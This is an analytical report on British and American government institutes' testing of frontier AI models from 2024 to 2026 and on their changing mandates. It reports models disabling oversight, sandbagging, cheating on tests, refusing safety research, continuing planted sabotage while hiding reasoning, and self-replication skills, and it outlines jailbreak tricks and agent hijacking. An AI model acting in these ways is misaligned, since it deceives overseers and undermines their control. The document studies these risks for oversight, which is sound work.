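The two institutes' results came closer to conflicting over o1. In the American test, o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges, including every one that any reference model solved, while the best reference model solved 14. In the British test, o1 scored below the upgraded Sonnet at both levels of difficulty, though the British institute considered the gap within the margin of error. Only the American result suggested that o1 was better at hacking than any model tested before it.

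The choice of challenges explains part of this. US AISI and UK AISI note that the three challenges only o1 solved in the American test all involved cryptography. The model solved one of them in all ten attempts, another in three and the last in just one, so its lead in that test depends partly on a single success. With so few tasks, chance also affects the scores more generally. The standard error, which measures how much a score might change with a different sample of tasks, was about 8 percentage points for o1's 45 per cent and nearly as much for the reference model's 35 per cent.

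The institutes tested the upgraded Sonnet for the first report and again, as a reference model, for the second. Its score on the American institute's hacking tests rose from 32.5 to 35 per cent, and its score on the British institute's apprentice-level tasks rose from 36 to 46 per cent. Its score for improving machine-learning models fell from 57 to 49 per cent, after the American institute changed the limits on each attempt. The model was the same, so these changes came from the tests and chance. Several are as large as the gaps between different models, which makes it hard to treat the o1 results as a conflict between the two institutes. If a release had depended on those results, though, someone would have had to choose which institute's to follow.

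### From the American finding to OpenAI's decision

The institutes did not state in either report that the model was safe to release or had crossed a threshold. In both, they told readers not to take the results as an indication of whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They called their findings preliminary and pointed out that judging the size of a risk would take evidence they had not gathered. The British skill scale, which runs up to the abilities of a well-resourced state, rates the difficulty of tasks. Its levels are not thresholds, because no consequence follows from reaching one.

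The developers made those judgements themselves. The American hacking result for o1 was the most striking capability finding in either report, and OpenAI had its own threshold in that area. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), the company's safety document for the release, mentions the institutes in one sentence, which states that they had tested a version of the model before deployment and that their evaluations were "not included in this report". Its account of o1's hacking ability omits the 45 per cent score and the three cryptography challenges.

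OpenAI relied there on its own tests, which used more than a hundred capture-the-flag challenges and allowed 12 attempts at each. o1 solved 46 per cent of the high-school challenges, 13 per cent of the university ones and 13 per cent of the professional ones. Its predecessor, o1-preview, had solved 50, 25 and 16 per cent. This comparison looks more like the British result than the American one. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which assigned the risk ratings, rated o1 "low" for cybersecurity because it judged that the model did not advance the exploitation of real-world weaknesses enough for a "medium" rating.

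Even if the American finding had persuaded OpenAI to raise o1's cybersecurity rating by one level, the company could still have released the model. Its rules at the time allowed it to deploy a model rated "medium" or below once safeguards were in place, and o1 was already "medium" overall because of its ratings for persuasion and for chemical and biological threats. Only a rise of two levels, to "high", would have blocked the release, and nothing in the American results suggested that much ability. None of the models solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team longer than 75 minutes.

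OpenAI may have left the institutes' results out of the o1 system card to let them announce their own findings, which they published 13 days after the card. However, the card did include results from two private evaluators of the same model: METR, a research nonprofit that tests for catastrophic risks, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly pursue goals of their own. It reported, for example, how often o1 tried to disable its oversight in Apollo's tests.

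Anthropic handled the Sonnet results in much the same way. Its *Model Card Addendum* mentions the joint testing twice but gives no findings from it. The company sorts its models by AI Safety Level (ASL), where a higher level requires stronger safeguards, and it concluded from its own evaluations that the upgraded Sonnet did not need the safeguards of ASL-3. In the launch announcement, Anthropic named the two institutes and separately reported its own finding that ASL-2 remained appropriate. The decision did not visibly take into account how easily both institutes had broken through the model's refusals. Those results may not have been relevant, since the company was asking whether the model was dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, and the institutes had tested how well the existing ones worked.

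The public documents show that both developers had the findings before they released the models. They attribute no delay, restriction or repair to the joint tests. OpenAI added safeguards to o1 after the institutes had tested it, but the institutes say the company already intended to include them. Either developer may have privately changed something after reading the results, but outsiders could not tell. The status publicly recorded for each model was the company's own rating, which is consistent with the institutes having an advisory role while the developers made the decisions.

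### Short access on the developers' terms

The main objection to the tests was that the institutes had too little time with the models and worked under conditions the companies set. Commentary on the earlier Sonnet's release in June 2024 had already raised the worry that the British testers' access was shallow.

The institutes conceded much of this. Both reports describe the time available only as a "limited period", so outsiders cannot compare it with the one to several weeks that UK AISI thought testing needed, depending on its depth. Both institutes expected users to find more ways to improve Sonnet's performance and get round its safeguards. In the o1 report, UK AISI wrote that it could not assess the ceiling of the model's hacking ability because of time constraints and other limits. Both institutes also spent far less on each task than a human worker would have cost, so a determined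 attacker with a larger budget might have got more out of the models.

More attempts of the same kind would probably not have helped much with Sonnet. When the American institute recalculated its hacking results with a limit of 50 messages instead of 100, the success rate fell by less than one percentage point. o1, by contrast, kept solving challenges after the other models had levelled off. The testers lacked time to build better software around the model. Such software can make a large difference, as it did in METR's tests of an earlier version of o1, which OpenAI describes in the system card. With basic software, o1 seemed to do worse than a publicly available model. After METR had adapted the software, the model did better than the best public model and about as well as people who had two hours for each task. Even then, METR estimated that around 70 per cent of the remaining failures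 were probably spurious, for instance because the model had used its tools incorrectly.

METR also lacked information that only OpenAI could supply, such as the formats in which the company had trained o1 to use tools. Similarly, the institutes received an early version of o1 that made errors when it called tools or formatted its output, so they had to write workarounds. They acknowledged that a version better suited to tool use might have scored higher on many of the tests. A developer can therefore affect the result without meaning to, through its choice of which version to hand over, when to do so, and how much to explain.

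The American institute did get deeper access to Sonnet through a reduced-safeguard version that Anthropic had never made public. It used this version to grade Sonnet's answers to harmful requests, because an ordinary version might have refused to process them. The published terms of the August 2024 agreements did not specify whether the institute would get such a version, and the institutes describe using it only for grading.

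The institutes replied to the objection that these were first steps. They planned longer tests of models already on the market, as far as their agreements with the companies allowed, and NIST described the work as in line with current best practice. OpenAI called its own evaluations a lower bound on the risk, and argued that releasing models gradually and watching how people used them would fill in what testing had missed. This answer is reasonable for a model with o1's abilities but would be a poor one for a model that could do serious damage in its first week.

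The objection weakens the reassuring findings, such as the British result that o1 was no better at hacking than its rivals, but barely affects the safeguard results. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, saw the Sonnet findings on biology and safeguards as alarming and as proof of the American institute's value. Its case on safeguards was strong, because a few public or lightly modified attacks had been enough to get past them. The biology results were more mixed. Sonnet scored best on multiple-choice questions about handling sequences, and the American institute had not tested the model's knowledge of biological weapons. The institute recommended human uplift studies in a laboratory, which take far longer than either developer's access seems to have allowed.

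## The 2025 renamings and what each institute stopped covering

In 2025 Britain and the United States both removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names. The British government did so in February and announced that its institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American government followed in June with a new list of tasks, which named fewer kinds of risk than before and added duties towards American industry. The British institute still continued much of the work that early critics had expected to end.

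### Paris and Munich, February 2025

Staff from the US AI Safety Institute, the office that tested American models, did not attend the AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The Trump administration had cancelled their trip, along with those of other officials from the Commerce and Homeland Security departments, according to Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025). Since the cancellations covered two departments, they may have had little to do with the institute itself. Vice President JD Vance led the American delegation, which included two officials from the White House science and technology office.

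Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Neither the US nor the UK signed the closing declaration (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). Britain's refusal surprised people more than America's. Meyer (2025), in the Fortune article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform*, treated it as part of a British strategy of aligning with President Trump.

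Three days after the summit, Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute had been renamed the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse as the risks the institute would study. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and the institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Kyle said in the release that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, its chair, said the focus had been on security from the start.

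Those assurances were hard to reconcile with the announcement that the institute would no longer cover bias. Meyer pointed out that Sunak's government had asked the institute to study social harms, including biased systems in transport and emergency services, and that the institute had invited grant applications on the subject. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told him that a range of harms to people and society might now go unaddressed. AI Now (2025), an American research institute, objected to the partnership with the defence laboratory. It saw a shift towards using frontier AI in defence and intelligence work, where the models' vulnerability to hacking could endanger national security.

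Ten days later Kyle (2025) answered part of the criticism in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee. He told her that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, such as a funding competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. Some government work on bias therefore continued, but it was no longer done by the people who test frontier models. A developer that gave the institute an unreleased model after February 2025 could not expect an official British finding on whether the model discriminated.

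Loss of control, the possibility that people can no longer direct or stop an advanced AI system, caused more confusion. The press release did not mention it, and Meyer concluded that the institute no longer appeared to focus on it. However, Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems would be "catastrophic". He repeated the concern to Onwurah in milder terms. The omission looks like a choice about publicity, since a government that wanted to sound optimistic about AI and close to Washington had reasons to lead with fraud and bioweapons.

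Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", an instruction that received less attention. Britain would not make the results public but would share them with its allies. He assured the conference that testing was not a barrier to market access. Ministers had said in 2023 that they were not responsible for release decisions, and Kyle now made the same promise in terms of trade, which is how the Americans would soon frame the matter.

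### The American mandate of June 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a name it kept until autumn 2026. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The complaint was odd, because the institute had never regulated anyone. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) set out six tasks for CAISI, and three passages in them affect its standing as an evaluator.

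Commerce told CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It did not define "demonstrable". On a narrow reading, the word covers dangers that testers can show in a present-day model, for example by having it break into a practice network. A broader reading would include early warning signs. Self-replication might count only on the broader reading, because testers can show that a model completes some of the steps needed to copy itself to another computer, but not that it would ever try to do so unprompted.

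Two other parts of the wording give CAISI some leeway. "Such as" makes the three named risks examples, and "focus" sets a priority without forbidding other work. CAISI could therefore test for loss of control without breaking its instructions, but its staff would have to argue that the risk was demonstrable, which they don't need to do for hacking. In August 2024, NIST had expected the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to support research "across a range of risk areas", without requiring that those risks be demonstrable.

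Commerce also made CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. CAISI was to coordinate with the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies, which is useful to a company that might otherwise hear from each separately. The role makes CAISI the US office most likely to see a new model first, but it is not exclusive and includes no power to approve a release. It also gives CAISI no priority over the British institute, because it applies only within the US government.

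The instruction to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology has more bearing on whose evaluation counts. Suppose the British institute finds that an American model can help somebody make a biological weapon, and the British government asks the developer to hold it back. CAISI ought to say whether the finding is correct, but because it also represents American interests, it has a reason to call the request unnecessary, and the best evidence for that would be a reassuring test result of its own. An outsider could not easily tell whether CAISI disagreed with the British on the science or was protecting American interests. The developer could also complain about the British request to the same office that tests its models.

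The instruction refers to regulation, and British testing in 2025 was voluntary. Kyle's promise about market access made it even harder for the Americans to call that testing a trade barrier. The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, was a much more obvious target. The instruction would apply more directly to Britain if Parliament passed the law that Labour had promised, with powers for the institute. Any minister drafting such a bill after June 2025 would have known that the American testing office had orders to resist regulation it considered burdensome.

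In the same sentence, Commerce told CAISI to help ensure American "dominance of international AI standards". Standards determine which tests people run and which scores they consider worrying, so a country that writes them influences findings made by others. In 2025 the British institute had a good claim to lead in this area. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes the institute's free testing software, including a program called Inspect, as the most widely used of any government's. Beaumont is the institute's director and hardly neutral, but the Americans aimed to dominate a field in which their closest partner already supplied many of the tools.

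Observers disagreed about how much had changed. A statement quoted by MacKenzie welcomed the news that the institute would continue its core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition. Both descriptions fit the text, because Commerce kept the agreements with developers and the tests for weapons and hacking but added tasks that serve American industry.

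### The two mandates side by side

The table compares only the instructions that the two governments announced for their institutes in 2025. Both institutes also did work that those instructions did not mention.

| Area | British institute, from February 2025 | American institute, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Named as a priority | Named as a demonstrable risk |
| Biological and chemical misuse | Named as a priority | Named as a demonstrable risk |
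| Loss of control | Missing from the press release, included in Kyle's speech and letter | Not mentioned |
| Societal harms | Bias and freedom of speech excluded, other harms not mentioned | Not mentioned as a subject for testing American models |
| Criminal misuse | New team with the Home Office, covering fraud and child sexual abuse | Not mentioned |
| Foreign models | Test models from any country | Test "adversary" models, including for hidden backdoors and foreign influence |
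| Foreign regulation | Not mentioned | Guard American technology against it |

Both governments kept hacking and biological and chemical weapons within their institutes' scope, so both institutes could still produce findings on the same model in those areas. They differed on foreign models. Almost every leading model is foreign to the British institute, including the American ones, and Kyle told it to apply the same scrutiny to all of them. CAISI's instructions separate American systems from those of adversaries, and tell it to search only the adversaries' systems for malign influence.

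### What the institutes worked on in 2025

The UK AI Security Institute still covered loss of control and societal impacts after it was renamed in February 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, draws on tests of more than 30 models and has a chapter on each subject. The report was the institute's first general account of its results. Until then it had shared them mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

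The UK institute's work on loss of control had grown. Staff built RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as buying computing power or passing a financial service's identity checks. On 11 of the tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models were succeeding more than 60 per cent of the time. They did best at the early steps, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. The tasks are simplified, and the institute thought current models were unlikely to complete the whole sequence in the real world.

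The institute also looked for sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do by deliberately doing badly on a test. Models could do this when told to. Staff then used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of earlier tests for signs of unprompted sandbagging. They found none, although in a few cases a model recognised that it was being tested and behaved differently. This is only moderately reassuring, because the monitor relied largely on models reasoning openly about their intentions.

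In a setup closer to real deployment, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research when placed in the role of coding assistants at an AI company (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). They found no confirmed sabotage, but two Anthropic models often refused to help with some of the research. One of the two was a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, so a British government body had examined an unreleased American model for behaviour that CAISI's instructions did not mention.

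The institute dropped bias but kept much of its other work on social harms. Its study of political persuasion, which had more than 76,000 participants and was published in Science, found that larger models were more persuasive. In a separate survey of about 2,000 people in Britain, a third had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year. There is much less public evidence of work on criminal misuse, the most prominent addition in February. It is not among the six research areas in the trends report, and Beaumont does not include it in his list of ten achievements for the year. The team may have worked privately with the Home Office, as one would expect with such material, but outsiders have little basis for judging its work.

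CAISI's main publications that autumn were about Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on 30 September, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow hostile instructions planted in the material they were working with. These are serious security findings, but Lutnick drew the commercial conclusion that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and short-sighted.

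CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. The British government had ruled out testing for political slant at its own institute. CAISI did such testing in 2025, but only for Chinese slant. In November it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*.

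CAISI seems to have published no 2025 counterpart to the joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Its DeepSeek evaluation included American models only for comparison, and all of them were already on the market. The public could see less about the testing of American models, but this doesn't show that private testing had stopped. Most of what is known about that testing comes from the companies.

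### The safeguard tests that OpenAI and Anthropic described

On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two institutes. Both companies described a process in which testers attacked the safeguards, the developer repaired them, and the testers attacked again. In the tests of late 2024, by contrast, each institute had a limited period with a nearly finished model.

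OpenAI gave the two institutes separate jobs, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and software on a user's behalf. It used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked it after the July release. It found two previously unknown security flaws but at first thought other protections made them useless to an attacker. Its staff then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which hostile text misleads the model into serving the attacker. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

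The British institute had worked since May on the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave it unusually deep access:

- prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public
- reduced-safeguard models
- the company's internal policy on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger
- the option of switching off individual protections, and the system that bans suspicious accounts.

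Its staff searched for universal jailbreaks, which get round safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests, and met OpenAI's staff about once a week. OpenAI responded to some of their reports by changing the product, and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or by retraining its filters. It also closed gaps that let harmful material pass unchecked by any filter.

OpenAI's account is more cautious than CEPA's statement that none of the vulnerabilities remained when GPT-5 came out. OpenAI reports the British institute's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger, but does not say that it fixed every vulnerability before the release. By the end, skilled testers could apparently still find a universal jailbreak, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that the company would probably have banned a real attacker.

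Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. The institutes tested these on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists much the same kinds of access as OpenAI gave the UK institute: prototypes, models with protections ranging from none to full, and internal documents. The testers could also see the filters' scores during testing, so they knew immediately whether an attack was getting closer to success.

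One flaw let testers get a request past the filters just by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed it. Others involved codes, swapped characters, or harmful text broken into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic patched the false-note problem and improved its detection of coded requests. One universal jailbreak exposed a weakness that a patch would not have fixed, so the company restructured its safeguards. That is a larger change than any publicly attributed to the joint tests of 2024.

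Anthropic credits "government red-teamers" jointly, so outsiders can't tell which institute found which flaw. OpenAI gave a more detailed account, in which the UK AI Security Institute did the biological work and CAISI did the agent work. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) presents the improvements as the result of CAISI's work in partnership with the UK institute. The UK institute described a successful collaboration with CAISI and claimed no particular finding for itself.

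Both institutes influenced the safeguards in 2025, the British one at least as much as the American. Neither company reported delaying a release because of a finding, or acting on a finding it disputed. OpenAI described the British work as continuous and not tied to any individual launch. This probably made the work more useful, but it also left testers no fixed point at which to ask the company to wait.

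The two governments confirmed the partnership in the Technology Prosperity Deal of 18 September 2025, which covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. The deal's text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America*, provides for the institutes to work towards best practices in measurement, improve their understanding of the most advanced models and exchange staff. The deal is not binding, and it does not cover who tests an unreleased model first or whether one institute may see what a developer has shown the other. The institutes were still cooperating in July 2026, when they jointly assessed the hacking ability of another Chinese model, as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records.

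### Britain's memoranda with developers

Britain relied on spoken promises and summit statements in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 its technology department signed memoranda with four developers. All four are voluntary and not legally binding, and testing takes up a small part of each. The department wanted the companies' help with public services, scientific research and economic growth, so it was courting them as investors and possible suppliers while its institute looked for faults in their models. This was a conflict of interest, though not an exact equivalent of CAISI's duty to American industry. The UK AI Security Institute has since moved and now lists the Cabinet Office as its parent department.

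Kyle announced the first memorandum together with the new name. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the company and the institute agree to continue their research on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, but the text does not mention access to unreleased models. In June, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) used looser wording, under which cooperation with the Canadian developer "may include exploring" research with the institute, for instance on society's resilience to AI. In July, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) raised the possibility of a new programme for sharing technical information.

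Google DeepMind went furthest. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), published in December, provides for "priority technical access to its frontier models" and lasts three years. Sunak had announced "early or priority access" in 2023, but the new wording omits "early". Priority access could still mean access before release, but the text doesn't specify that. The UK signed with Google LLC of Mountain View, California, so even its agreement with London's best-known AI laboratory is with an American company.

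*Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) describes planned research, including work on ways to monitor a model's reasoning, the effects of AI on users' wellbeing and its impact on the labour market. The last two subjects are societal, a field the government had seemed to be leaving ten months earlier.

The memoranda do not explain how the British institute got the deep access it had in summer 2025. Its work with OpenAI began in May, two months before OpenAI signed its memorandum, and Anthropic refers to separate agreements with each institute. The detailed terms of access are probably in unpublished documents. All four memoranda leave room for such documents, since they state that they do not affect any binding agreements between the parties.

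In January 2026 a member of Parliament noted that Google DeepMind had let the institute test Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister (Narayan, 2026) declined to give a "running commentary" on which models the institute was testing or could access, citing commercial and security sensitivities. The minister said the institute would aim to publish results where possible.

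The minister's refusal to answer means that a company can skip the British test without the public learning of it from the government. There are reasonable grounds for refusing, since a developer may not want competitors to know that a new model exists, and the institute needs the developer's goodwill to get the next one. But the question was about models already on sale, so a yes or no would have revealed little. OpenAI and Anthropic had at least described some of their tests themselves. Neither xAI nor Meta had signed one of the 2025 memoranda, and the refusal left the public with almost no information about those two companies' testing.

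### Whether loss of control was left to Britain

If the American institute stopped looking at loss of control, the British institute is the only one of the two that evaluates models against thresholds for that risk. The mandates and the published work both support the claim that it stopped. Kyle told the British institute to study the risk, while Lutnick's list for CAISI did not include it and his word "demonstrable" makes it harder to include. The British institute tested for self-replication, sandbagging and sabotage, and CAISI published nothing comparable in 2025.

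The closest American work concerned cheating. According to NIST, CAISI built a tool to search the transcripts of its past evaluations and found models that had cheated on coding and hacking tests. At about the same time, British staff were searching their own transcripts for models that hid their abilities. CAISI treated cheating as a measurement problem because it makes scores unreliable, though such behavior might also interest anyone worried about control. CAISI did not try to determine whether a model understood that it was breaking the rules, according to NIST.

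There is good reason to doubt that the renaming caused the gap. The American institute did not test for self-replication or sabotage in the 2024 joint tests, before it was renamed. The two institutes' coverage diverged in 2025 largely because the British institute did more. CAISI may also test for these dangers in private. OpenAI wrote that CAISI evaluates its models on hacking, chemistry and biology, and "other national security-relevant domains", which it did not name. A model would need hacking skills to escape its developer's control, so CAISI's cyber tests cover part of the danger whatever their official purpose.

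The UK institute measures skills that would help a model evade control, but it has not said what score should stop a release. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test for similar dangers, so a developer can still get a second opinion if only one government has tested its model.

Of the two governments, only Britain's was publicly known in 2025 to be running its own tests of frontier models for loss of control, persuasion and emotional dependence. Its findings on these risks had a standing that its findings on hacking lacked, because there were no American results to compare them with. But if the British institute lost access to a model, there might be no government findings on these risks at all.

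## Mythos Preview and the renegotiated American agreements, January to May 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided against a public release. It gave the model to more than 40 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could repair their systems before criminals obtained a similar model. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, its early finds included a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The British institute published its test results within a week. The American institute reportedly tested the model too, but seems to have published nothing about it.

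By then Anthropic had already decided to restrict the release of Mythos Preview. In the model's system card, Anthropic attributes this decision to its own testing, in which the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company adds in a footnote that its safety framework did not require the restriction. It also gave the model to outside testers, including "government organizations" it does not name. They looked at hacking, loss of control, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic considered their results in its overall risk assessment but doesn't say the release depended on any of them.

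### The British hacking tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results on 13 April in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. One of its two kinds of test was the capture-the-flag challenge, also used in the 2024 joint tests. Most of the institute's challenges at that time were at the non-expert or apprentice level. It has since added practitioner and expert levels, and no model could complete an expert task before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at expert tasks 73 per cent of the time, averaged over five attempts at each task. This is a stricter measure than the Pass@10 scores of 2024, which counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded.

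AISI built cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model attacks from beginning to end, because capture-the-flag challenges test skills in isolation and a real intruder has to chain dozens of steps across several machines. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

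Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. It is much more certain that the model can complete the attack at all. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The model was still making progress as it approached that limit, and AISI thought a higher limit would have raised its score.

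Mythos Preview failed to complete the other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this does not necessarily mean the model is bad at such attacks, because the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial part.

AISI also qualified the successes. Its staff had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The ranges had no defenders looking for intruders and lacked security tools that real networks often have. The model was also not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

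The lack of a penalty affects how to read a score of 3 in 10. An attacker can fail seven times and keep trying on an unwatched network, but repeated attempts are worth much less on a monitored one, where the first failure may alert staff who then lock the attacker out. AISI planned new ranges with active monitoring and response, which it also needed because undefended ranges would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. In the meantime it advised organisations to install security updates regularly, control who has access to their systems and keep thorough logs.

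### The newer version in May

On 13 May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* updated the April figures with results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the earlier Mythos Preview each completed it in 3 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

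The rise from three successes to six could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least that far ahead in up to about one comparison in eight. Cooling Tower is better evidence of a real improvement, since the earlier version never completed it.

AISI pointed out that a model's abilities can jump without a new release. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Anthropic's partners received the newer version, so the finding AISI published in April understated the abilities of the model they ended up with. A developer that keeps training a model after submitting it can make a government's finding obsolete without breaking any promise. No published term of the British or American agreements specifies when a company must resubmit an updated model.

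AISI was also running out of hard tasks. It estimates how long a task, measured in a human expert's time, a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above even the faster trend, but AISI could not tell how far above, because it had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

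### Whether the model would sabotage safety research

Both institutes' instructions cover hacking. AISI also tested whether Mythos Preview would sabotage AI safety research, a danger that CAISI's instructions do not mention. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues examined what a model would do as a research agent at an AI company, given work meant to make future models safer. They tested early versions of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 before release, along with two older models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

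In the main test, each model worked alone through tasks drawn from 297 scenarios. The scenarios varied in the purpose of the research, the method, and whether the work threatened the model's own continued operation. Souly and colleagues had used a similar design in 2025. They paired safety research with ordinary research, and added versions without the threat, so they could see what a model was reacting to.

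A language model searched the new transcripts for sabotage, and people checked what it flagged. None of the four models had sabotaged anything, and the few apparent cases were grading mistakes. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused to help, unlike some of the models in the 2025 study. All four models sometimes completed only part of a task.

The researchers then tried a less natural test. They had another model write realistic records of an agent sabotaging its work, cut them off at various points, and gave them to the tested model as its own history. For example, if a record showed the agent quietly spoiling the training data for a safety filter, the tested model could point out the problem and repair it, or carry on spoiling the data. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, 3 per cent for Opus 4.6 and zero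 for Opus 4.7.

Mythos Preview was also much more likely than Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 to hide what it was doing. AISI's blog post of the same title covers cases in which the record already contained reasoning about sabotage and the model carried on. Mythos Preview's private reasoning did not match what it told the user in 65 per cent of these cases, compared with between 5 and 8 per cent for the other two models. The institute did not know what caused the difference.

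These numbers do not mean that Mythos Preview would sabotage 7 per cent of real projects, because a model will seldom find itself halfway through a sabotage attempt that it did not start. AISI notes, however, that this could happen in a laboratory where several models take over one another's work. The absence of spontaneous sabotage is more direct evidence, but all four models could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked, and a model that knows it is being watched may behave better. Opus 4.7 was especially prone to noticing unprompted that it was being tested, which makes its lack of spontaneous sabotage harder to trust.

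Anthropic judged the overall risk from misaligned models to be very low, but higher than for its earlier models. Nobody can compare the British sabotage results with American ones, because CAISI has published none.

### What the American institute did with the same model

Before any outside release, Anthropic briefed senior US officials on Mythos Preview's offensive and defensive cyber capabilities. A company official told Nextgov/FCW (*Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations*, 2026) that the discussions included CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American infrastructure from hackers. Anthropic also offered to help the government evaluate the model, but Platformer could not establish at the time of Anthropic's announcement whether officials had accepted.

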